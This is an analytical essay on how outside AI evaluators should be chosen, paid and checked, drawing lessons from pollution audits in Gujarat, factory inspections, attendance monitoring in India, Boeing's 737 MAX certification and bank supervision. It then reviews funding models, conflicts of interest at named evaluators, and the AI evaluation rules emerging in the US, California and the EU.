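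OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed, what safety staff recommended for each one and what the committee decided. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose part of that record in its first annual report on its mission, including when the committee had delayed a model and how the committee learned of safety incidents.

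## What happened when other fields delegated their monitoring?

The best experimental evidence on how to choose and pay outside monitors comes from factories in western India. The factories were customers of the auditors who measured their pollution, a conflict of interest that many AI evaluators share.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, take samples of waste water and boiler smoke, and report to both the factory and the state regulator.

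*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plant operators all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports.

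A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants paid only about 24,000 on average. With fees that low, many auditors were probably skipping some of the samples and making up the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit audits. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

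1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

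Auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but the visits were unannounced. Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect them. The table shows how many readings of particles in boiler smoke fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Who took the reading | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
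| Colleges, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported most plants as just under the limit, where a reading is less likely to attract the regulator's attention. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, while the back-checks found 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Auditors clearly still made up some readings, since they reported far more just below the limit than the colleges found.

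Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so it is unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

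The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment, even if the auditor reported the excess honestly.

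### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment does not show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant under that system got all the parts. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately.

The parts also depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If colleges did back-checks but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And if the regulator assigned auditors at random but the fee stayed below the cost of sampling, they could not afford to take the samples.

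The bonus for accuracy started a year after the rest of the new system. When it did, reported pollution at plants under that system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, interrupting a steady decline. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But this evidence is weaker than the main result, because the researchers did not randomise when the bonus started and also reassigned auditors at the start of each year.

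The bonus was probably too small to work alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously taken no samples would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit to do the job properly. An auditor who fell from the best-paid half to the worst-paid quarter lost only 17,500 rupees. On these averages, an auditor who thought only about that year's fee would still have skipped the sampling. Auditors may also have feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme, though the experiment specified neither penalty.

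Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in January 2015 because of these findings. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work. 3ie does not mention central payment or pay for accuracy. If the regulator left those out, the experiment gives no direct evidence on how well random assignment and double-checking work on their own.

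The full package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers estimated its benefits at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

For AI oversight, the most useful finding is that the same audit firm reported differently under different rules. An evaluator with honest staff and a good record could still produce more lenient reports for a developer that chooses and pays it. The back-checks would be harder to copy, because a college could return ten days later, use the same technology and get a number to compare with the auditor's, while an evaluator's opinion that a model is not deceptive has no such number behind it. Random assignment was also practical in Gujarat because 42 audit firms were at work there in the first year of the experiment, whereas AI developers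 share a handful of evaluators.

### Which factory inspectors record fewer problems?

Clothing and electronics brands pay inspectors, called social auditors, to check whether their suppliers use child labour, underpay workers or lock fire exits. These inspections can fail badly. In 2012, social auditors certified the working conditions at a factory in Pakistan. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

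*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory so that permanent differences between factories would not distort the results. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Feature of the audit | Compared with | Violations recorded |
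|---|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | A team new to the factory | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid | The brand paid | 8% fewer |
| All-female team | All-male team | 6% more |
| Mixed team | All-male team | 7% more |

Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses also recorded about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. Teams with more experienced members recorded more violations too, although each extra year added less than the one before. Short and colleagues found no clear effect from postgraduate degrees. Teams recorded slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the difference may have been due to chance.

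The researchers had no back-checks, so they do not know how many violations each factory really had. A returning auditor might record fewer violations because the factory had fixed problems since the previous visit, so the researchers adjusted for the number of audits each factory had already had. The auditing company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that returning auditors went to better factories. The evidence is still weaker than a randomised experiment would provide.

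The payment effect, about half a violation per audit, also looks small beside the false reports in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so an inspector risked less by upsetting a supplier if the brand remained the important customer. In Gujarat, the plants controlled both the fee and the choice of auditor. If this explanation is right, it does less harm for a developer to pay an evaluator when someone else chooses the evaluator. But the study did not test this explanation, and an average of half a violation could still include serious ones, such as a locked fire exit.

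An AI evaluation organisation could easily record who was on each team, what training they had and whether they had worked with the developer before, then check whether any of these predicted milder findings. But Short and colleagues could count violations because the inspectors answered the same yes-or-no questions at every factory, and AI evaluators have no common list of questions. If one team reports three worrying behaviours in a model and another reports six, the second team may have looked harder, or it may have counted variations of one behaviour separately.

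### Cameras for teachers

Attendance is much easier to observe than pollution or working conditions. Two attempts to improve attendance in India's Udaipur district had very different results, and the accuracy of the records does not seem to explain the difference.

Banerjee and Duflo cite surveys across India in which more than 24% of teachers and more than 40% of health workers were absent when someone came to check.

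Seva Mandir, a nongovernmental organisation, ran about 150 small schools in remote villages. Each had one teacher and closed whenever that teacher was absent. Managers scolded teachers who were often absent and threatened to dismiss them, but the absence rate was still 44% in August 2003.

Seva Mandir then gave cameras to the teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011, *Incentives Work*). Every day, a pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of lessons. The camera stamped the date and time on each picture, and a seal showed whether anyone had tampered with the settings. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

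Teachers' pay depended on the photographs. A teacher received 500 rupees for up to ten days' work in a month and 50 rupees for each further day, so someone who worked 20 days earned 1,000 rupees. Teachers at 56 comparison schools received 1,000 rupees a month regardless of attendance. They also got the usual reminder that Seva Mandir could dismiss them for missing work, though it dismissed nobody during the study.

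The researchers judged the result by sending people to all the schools once a month without warning, rather than relying on the cameras. Over 30 months, these visitors found teachers absent 21% of the time at the schools with cameras and 42% of the time at the others.

The visitors saw no sign that teachers paid for attendance were sitting in the classroom and doing nothing. When a camera school was open, its teacher was as likely to be teaching as a teacher at a comparison school. After a year, pupils at the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. After two and a half years, they were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved on to a formal primary school.

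Both the cameras and the pay could have changed the teachers' behaviour. To separate the two, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan looked at how the reward for working one more day changed during a month. A teacher's first ten days brought no immediate gain, but moved her closer to the days that paid extra. The count went back to zero at the start of each month. The researchers' statistical model of how teachers responded to these changes suggested that money alone could explain the difference in attendance. The model also predicted attendance well at the comparison schools, which had not been used to build it.

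### Exemptions for nurses

Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, studied a similar problem among government nurses. A nongovernmental organisation recorded whether nurses were at their rural health centres, and the government promised to punish those who were absent most often. At first the scheme worked extremely well.

After a few months, the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which absence did not count against them. Banerjee and colleagues found that the scheme had no effect eighteen months after it began.

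Suppose a nurse is supposed to work 20 days in a month and comes in on only eight. Her recorded absence rate is 60%. If the administration then exempts ten of the days she missed, only ten days count, and she missed two of them, so her rate falls to 20%. She no longer looks like one of the worst offenders, even though nobody has falsified the attendance record.

In the nurse scheme, one organisation kept the records and another decided what to do about them. The camera scheme avoided this weakness because Seva Mandir employed the teachers, paid them by a fixed formula and wanted the schools open. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that getting nurses to work was a low priority for the health administration, and that supervisors soon undermine penalties if they have any discretion over them.

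More accurate monitoring would not have helped, because the administration already knew who was absent. The same problem limited the benefits of honest audits in Gujarat, where the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties on plants only slightly over the limit.

Better attendance did not bring in more patients either. According to J-PAL, researchers found an average of fewer than one patient at a health centre at any time, compared with two or three a couple of years earlier. This makes the comparison with the schools imperfect, because teachers who turned up already had pupils waiting. With so few patients, the health administration may also have had less reason to fight with its staff over attendance.

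AI developers have similar discretion over consequences. A company can promise to hold back any model that fails a test, then decide that a particular failure does not count, or that an update is too minor to need the test. An evaluator with excellent access cannot prevent this unless it can also publish what happened. Seva Mandir could base teachers' pay directly on photographs because a photograph settles whether a teacher was at school, but few findings about an AI model are clear enough for a developer to attach an automatic penalty to them.

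### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The auditors in Gujarat spent three days a year at each plant. A monitor who works inside an organisation sees much more, but may depend on that organisation for pay and promotion. American aviation has used such monitors for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design but has too few staff to check all the details, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf.

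The FAA used to appoint these people individually, and they dealt directly with its specialists. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed its own, and the FAA supervised the programme as a whole. About 1,500 Boeing employees held this authority while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given a false reading.

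The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes and published its findings in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

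The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. This shows that many of the people the FAA relied on felt a conflict between their two roles. It does not show that they gave in to the pressure, or that pressure explains why nobody reported the simulator test.

Some of the failures happened at the FAA itself. Its specialists objected that debris from a broken engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cables, but FAA managers accepted Boeing's design. More independent monitors at Boeing would have made no difference in that case, because the managers had already heard about the problem from their own experts.

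Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it and give these employees advisers from its own staff. The law also forbids companies from interfering with the employees' work. An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the programme and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that the company could still punish these employees through their pay or their ranking for layoffs.

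The FAA took back some of the work as well. In 2019, its own inspectors began issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025, the agency let Boeing issue certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA. This is a partial back-check, because the agency can compare the problems its own inspectors find with those that Boeing's employees find. But Boeing knows which weeks are the FAA's and could take more care in them.

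A developer's own safety staff are in much the same position as Boeing's employees, since the company that wants to release the model also decides their pay. Embedded evaluators are better protected because another organisation employs them, although the developer can still end their access. AI has no close equivalent to the legal authority behind the Boeing employees. The FAA has detailed written standards to apply and can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground a fleet, while an embedded evaluator can usually only report its findings.

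### Bank examiners

Government bank examiners do not depend on the banks for their pay, but they may spend years working alongside the same bankers. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of large banks, where it had teams of examiners on site.

In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim described examiners who deferred to the banks and avoided confronting them. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks. This is one person's impression, but if it is even roughly right, rotating examiners after several years is much too late to prevent it.

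In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi measured leniency by comparing the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same bank. Many American banks with a state charter alternate between the two supervisors, usually every 12 or 18 months. The rotation follows rules set in advance, so a bank in trouble cannot wait for the more lenient supervisor. The ratings can be compared because both supervisors use the same scale, which runs from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one close to failure.

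Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors reversed some of these downgrades when their turn came. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more problem loans and lower profits, and held more capital relative to their risks.

This difference alone does not prove that the state supervisors were wrong, since the federal ones might have been too harsh. But where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks later failed and fewer repaid their government aid. This is evidence against the state supervisors, though it does not prove that leniency caused these outcomes, because weak local economies could have contributed to both.

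Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there. State and federal examiners gave different weight to local economic conditions, and differences in resources explained some of the gap between their ratings. A state supervisor who worries that a harsh rating will reduce lending in a struggling town may be acting honestly. This only partly fits the definition of capture, because the supervisor leans towards the bank's interests out of concern for the town rather than loyalty to the bank.

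Alternating supervisors would also be useful in AI. If two evaluators with different backers took turns examining the same company, a consistent gap between their assessments would show that at least one was biased, even if nobody knew the correct assessment. But such a gap would be harder to detect than in banking, where Agarwal and colleagues could average over many banks and years. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and each model differs from the last. If one evaluator approved the spring model and another criticised the autumn one, the reason might be that the autumn model was worse.

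### Does it help to rotate inspectors?

Many fields limit how long a monitor may work with the same organisation. This follows Tirole's argument that long relationships give monitors and the people they check more chances to return favours. Gujarat's limit was three years. According to Short and colleagues, companies that report greenhouse gas emissions in California must change verification firms every six years.

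The debate over rotating monitors has lasted longest in financial auditing. Before the United States reformed the profession in 2002, three former heads of the country's financial regulator testified that companies should have to change audit firms. Congress required only the partners in charge of an audit to change, every five years. The European Union now generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member states may allow longer.

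The factory study provides some evidence for rotating individuals. Teams with a returning member recorded 4% fewer violations, and Short and colleagues advise brands to insist on new staff from time to time. The researchers could not establish why. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may recheck the problems found last time and miss new ones. Fresh staff would help in both cases. Some auditing companies said that people who already know a factory can finish sooner, so fresh staff also cost more.

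Gujarat shows that rotating auditors does little if the monitored party chooses the replacement. The three-year limit was already in force when auditors were falsely reporting 29% of readings as legal. A plant that had to give up a lenient auditor could hire another lenient one.

A new auditor also makes mistakes while learning about the client. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, studied Italy, which has long required companies to change audit firms. They found that audited accounts were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years. Duflo and colleagues accept this difficulty and suggest that auditors should stay for more than a year where a client's business takes time to learn.

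The same trade-off applies to embedded AI evaluators. Suppose a researcher needs two months to learn how a developer's training and monitoring systems work. That is half of a four-month assignment, like Apollo's at OpenAI, but only about 8% of a two-year assignment. The longer assignment also gives her much more time to adopt the engineers' view of which risks matter.

An evaluator could do this by replacing a few of its staff at a time. Replacing the whole organisation, as California and the European Union require, is much harder when so few have the necessary skills. Gradual replacement preserves what the team has learned about the developer, but longer-serving members may also teach newcomers what to overlook.

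## Who should choose, pay and check the evaluators?

An outside evaluator needs both money and access, and these can come from different parties. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators are currently funded by a mixture of payments from developers and donations. They list alternatives, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't yet recommend any, because there is little evidence on how well each would work.

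| Who pays | Who can withdraw the money | Who can withdraw the access | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under review | The developer | The developer | Towards findings the developer can accept |
| Philanthropists | The donors | The developer | Towards the donors' concerns, and towards keeping access |
| A pooled levy on developers | Whoever runs the pool | The developer, unless the levy comes with a duty to cooperate | Towards whoever controls the pool |
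| Insurers | The insurer | The developer, which may then lose its cover | Towards losses that the policy covers |
| Government | Ministers or legislators | The developer, unless the law compels access | Towards the government's priorities |

Even when someone else pays an evaluator, the developer can deny it access unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires the developer to cooperate.

### Five sources of money

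Auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine can end up rubber-stamping those companies' work. Brundage and colleagues say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and warn that the bias can be unconscious. A fixed fee, paid whatever the findings, removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the company.

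Donations avoid that problem but are hard to rely on. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for AI assessments unpredictable and insufficient. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months (CNBC, 2026). This is a lot of money for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, but donors who increase their giving this fast can also cut it. Donors may also have strong views on AI. If they give because they fear it, an evaluator might raise money more easily with alarming results than with reassuring ones, although this is speculative.

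Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Even a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a company with sales of $50 billion, more than three times what METR received in 2024. With a common fund, no single company could punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee. But if contributions were voluntary, a company could leave the fund, and if the companies ran it together, they could stop funding an evaluator that all of them disliked. The fund therefore needs compulsory contributions and managers whom the companies do not appoint.

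Insurers have a direct interest in accurate risk estimates. Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage caused by a developer's models. If it puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1% when the true chance is 2%, it expects to pay out $10 million a year but will pay $20 million on average, so it should be willing to spend a good deal on an audit that would correct the mistake. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural principals for this reason. Two of the paper's many contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, so the argument comes partly from people with a stake in it.

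However, the insurer has no financial interest in losses above the policy limit. A disaster that did $100 billion of damage would cost this insurer no more than one that did $1 billion, so it has little reason to pay for research into which is more likely. Insurers may also decline to cover AI at all. Some have asked regulators for permission to exclude it, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

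A government can pay for evaluation without developers' money and can pass a law compelling access. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But a government that counts on AI for economic growth has a reason to prefer mild findings. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC describes him as unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. Government evaluators also rarely publish much about their assessments, though the British institute publishes more than most.

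### Accenture's work for Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was a company it already did business with. On September 18, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

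Anthropic (2025) had announced a different partnership with Accenture the previous December, a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Accenture therefore benefits when its clients choose Claude. A report from Faculty that Claude was unsafe could make it harder for another part of Accenture to sell its services.

Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. It acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see, or how they should report. It said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". It was also discussing pilot projects with METR and other nonprofits, in which the nonprofits would use their own funds.

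Paying an evaluator now makes sense because no industry pool exists, and waiting for one could delay embedded evaluation by years. A large consulting firm can also supply staff that small nonprofits do not have. But urgency does not explain why the evaluator had to be a company that also helps sell the product. Neither Anthropic's nor Accenture's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic did not respond to NPR, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

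On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". It set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

1. AI developers at the frontier do not own or govern it.
2. It has no other significant commercial business with them.
3. It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

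The letter does not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, so Anthropic's fee is compatible with it as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results. The joint business group, however, conflicts with the letter. On a plain reading of the second condition, Accenture could comply only by giving up one of its two roles. Evaluators drafted the letter, and a ban on other business favours specialist nonprofits like theirs over the consulting firms that might compete with them. That is a reason to examine the condition carefully, but it does not reduce Accenture's conflict of interest.

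Accenture may also have less freedom to publish than evaluators with fewer commercial ties. Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they establish a working relationship (Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Faculty seems to be a new firm, although Anthropic said in September that it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

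### METR's refusal of payment

METR has gone further than the letter requires. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It did not accept payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

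David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR itself has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR also uses developers' products without paying for all the computing power. NPR reports that METR acknowledged that this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

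The Hugging Face investigation shows how this can affect a report even when no money changes hands. OpenAI first planned to give the investigators two days on site, then extended the work to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they said their decisions on drafting, editing and redaction had been influenced by the concern that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

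That concern is reasonable, and a public-spirited evaluator may feel it more strongly than one that works for the fee. By refusing payment, METR therefore answers the criticism about money, but it still depends on developers for access. The remedy is a right to investigate serious incidents, so that an evaluator does not have to please the developer to get access.

A signed agreement offers only partial protection. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint about its four-month assignment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said this might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result.

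### What each safeguard would prevent

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Shopping is a problem even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. A developer assigned one at random has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it can privately try all five and publish only the most favourable report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, provided the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

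A third party could prevent this by assigning the evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* suggests a weaker version, in which brokers bring evaluators and companies together. Assignment would achieve little if the developer could veto individual people. In many of its November agreements, OpenAI approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI. A developer does need to keep out someone who poses a security risk, but it could ask the third party to exclude that person instead of deciding alone.

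Standard terms would also make it harder for a developer to reward the evaluators it likes. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI lasts four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. This difference is not evidence of favouritism, since some tasks take longer than others, but readers have no benchmark for judging whether six weeks was what the task needed or all that OpenAI would allow.

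Limits on an evaluator's other business with the developer address the conflict at Accenture, where the developer can reward the evaluator through a contract unrelated to the evaluation. A developer can also reward an evaluator by buying it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. But an evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, so the limits should cover acquisitions too.

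Individual evaluators can also hope that a mild report will help them get a job at the company they evaluate. A cooling-off period, which is a minimum gap between working for an evaluator and working for a company it evaluates, makes a job offer a less effective reward. It also stops a company's former employees from judging work they have just helped to produce. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that American state bank examiners were lenient in the hope of jobs at banks, so the danger may be smaller than people assume. However, AI developers pay far more than most nonprofits, and the field is small. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols.

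Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount a report, but it does not remove the conflict. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most AI evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. METR's critics can quote its list of ties partly because METR published it. If only the most open evaluators disclose their conflicts, they will look worse than those that say nothing, so disclosure works better if all evaluators are required to do it.

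None of these measures shows that an evaluator is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a team qualified to examine biological risks would not automatically be qualified to examine information security. Because an evaluator could pass the accreditation exam and still skip work later, Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to audit the auditors.

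Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects the firms auditing companies listed in the United States. An AI version would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. To catch skimming, it would need to recheck evaluators' work, so developers would have to give a second outsider access to the same secrets. The body would also need its own funding. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies help fund separate research into the quality of audits. That would bring back the original conflict of interest unless someone else controlled the money.

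### Employees who speak and researchers who probe

In their letter, the evaluators also ask for protection from retaliation. The three dismissals at OpenAI in October show why such a rule is hard to write. A spokesperson told CNBC that the employees had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

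Both accounts could be partly true, because telling an evaluator something important may mean handling sensitive information. A rule that only banned retaliation would leave the employee and the company arguing over which account fits. A clearer rule would state in advance which evaluators employees may talk to, about what, and how. The company could not then treat a conversation that kept to those terms as a breach in itself.

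Researchers outside the company face legal threats instead of dismissal. Some faults appear only in ordinary use. For example, someone who spreads a harmful project across several accounts may get help that a single account would be refused. An evaluator who tests this with special access learns little about how the company treats ordinary customers, but one who uses ordinary accounts may break the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for testing done in good faith. It would apply only to those who follow established good practice, so that real attackers could not use it as an excuse.

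### AEF-1 and the missing sixteen days

Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum working conditions. It includes questions about those conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR describes the answers SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, gave for its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for the assessment before the release. SecureBio narrowed the assessment to fit, but then received only four. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio could not make OpenAI wait, but because it reported against a common standard, readers can see that it had a fifth of the recommended time.

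Evaluators other than SecureBio are also rushed. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said companies could nearly dictate the terms because they "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insisted on at least 20 days might lose the work to one that accepted four. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

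### How much the rules settle

The White House accord lets each company choose its outside auditor or evaluator. It does not specify how the review should work, and CNBC notes that funding, access and reporting remain unsettled. The accord sets no penalty for a false report, although a company that lied to investors or customers could still break other laws.

In the European Union, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must get independent evaluations of models that pose "systemic risks" if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that sign comply with the AI Act. Meta had not signed by January 2026. A January article in Fortune (2026) explains that the developer selects the evaluator and must give it free access to the model. Free access saves the evaluator the cost of running the model but doesn't cover staff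 pay. Under the code, developers send outside evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator sees more than the public does.

The AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so the developer does not choose the evaluator or decide whether to give it access. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. The article does not provide for fines on an evaluator that skips its tests and writes a false report.

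In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The idea behind SB 813 came from the policy nonprofit Fathom, which proposed that the government license private organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start rubber-stamping.

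A licence determines who may audit, but not who picks the auditor for a particular company, who pays, or who reads the report. If developers still choose and pay the auditor, licensing leaves the problem that Gujarat had with its certified auditors. The threat of losing a licence can deter false reports, but only if someone checks the audits. A registry is even weaker, though it could help a regulator or a journalist find every report by an auditor who turned out to be unreliable.

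The FRONTIER Act, which representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would bring independent verification organisations into federal law. These organisations would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An August article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for this work and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Fathom helped to draft the bill, and OpenAI supports the provision on verification organisations. A market would increase the number of evaluators, but it would make them more independent only if customers wanted accurate reports, and a developer buying a certificate may not care whether the report behind it is accurate.

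### Too few people for strict rules

The strongest practical objection to all this is that too few people can do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the most capable AI. A team of six at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 of them. If Krell is right that six people cannot audit such a company, and a proper team needs 30, the six companies would need 180 people, which could be most of those staff.

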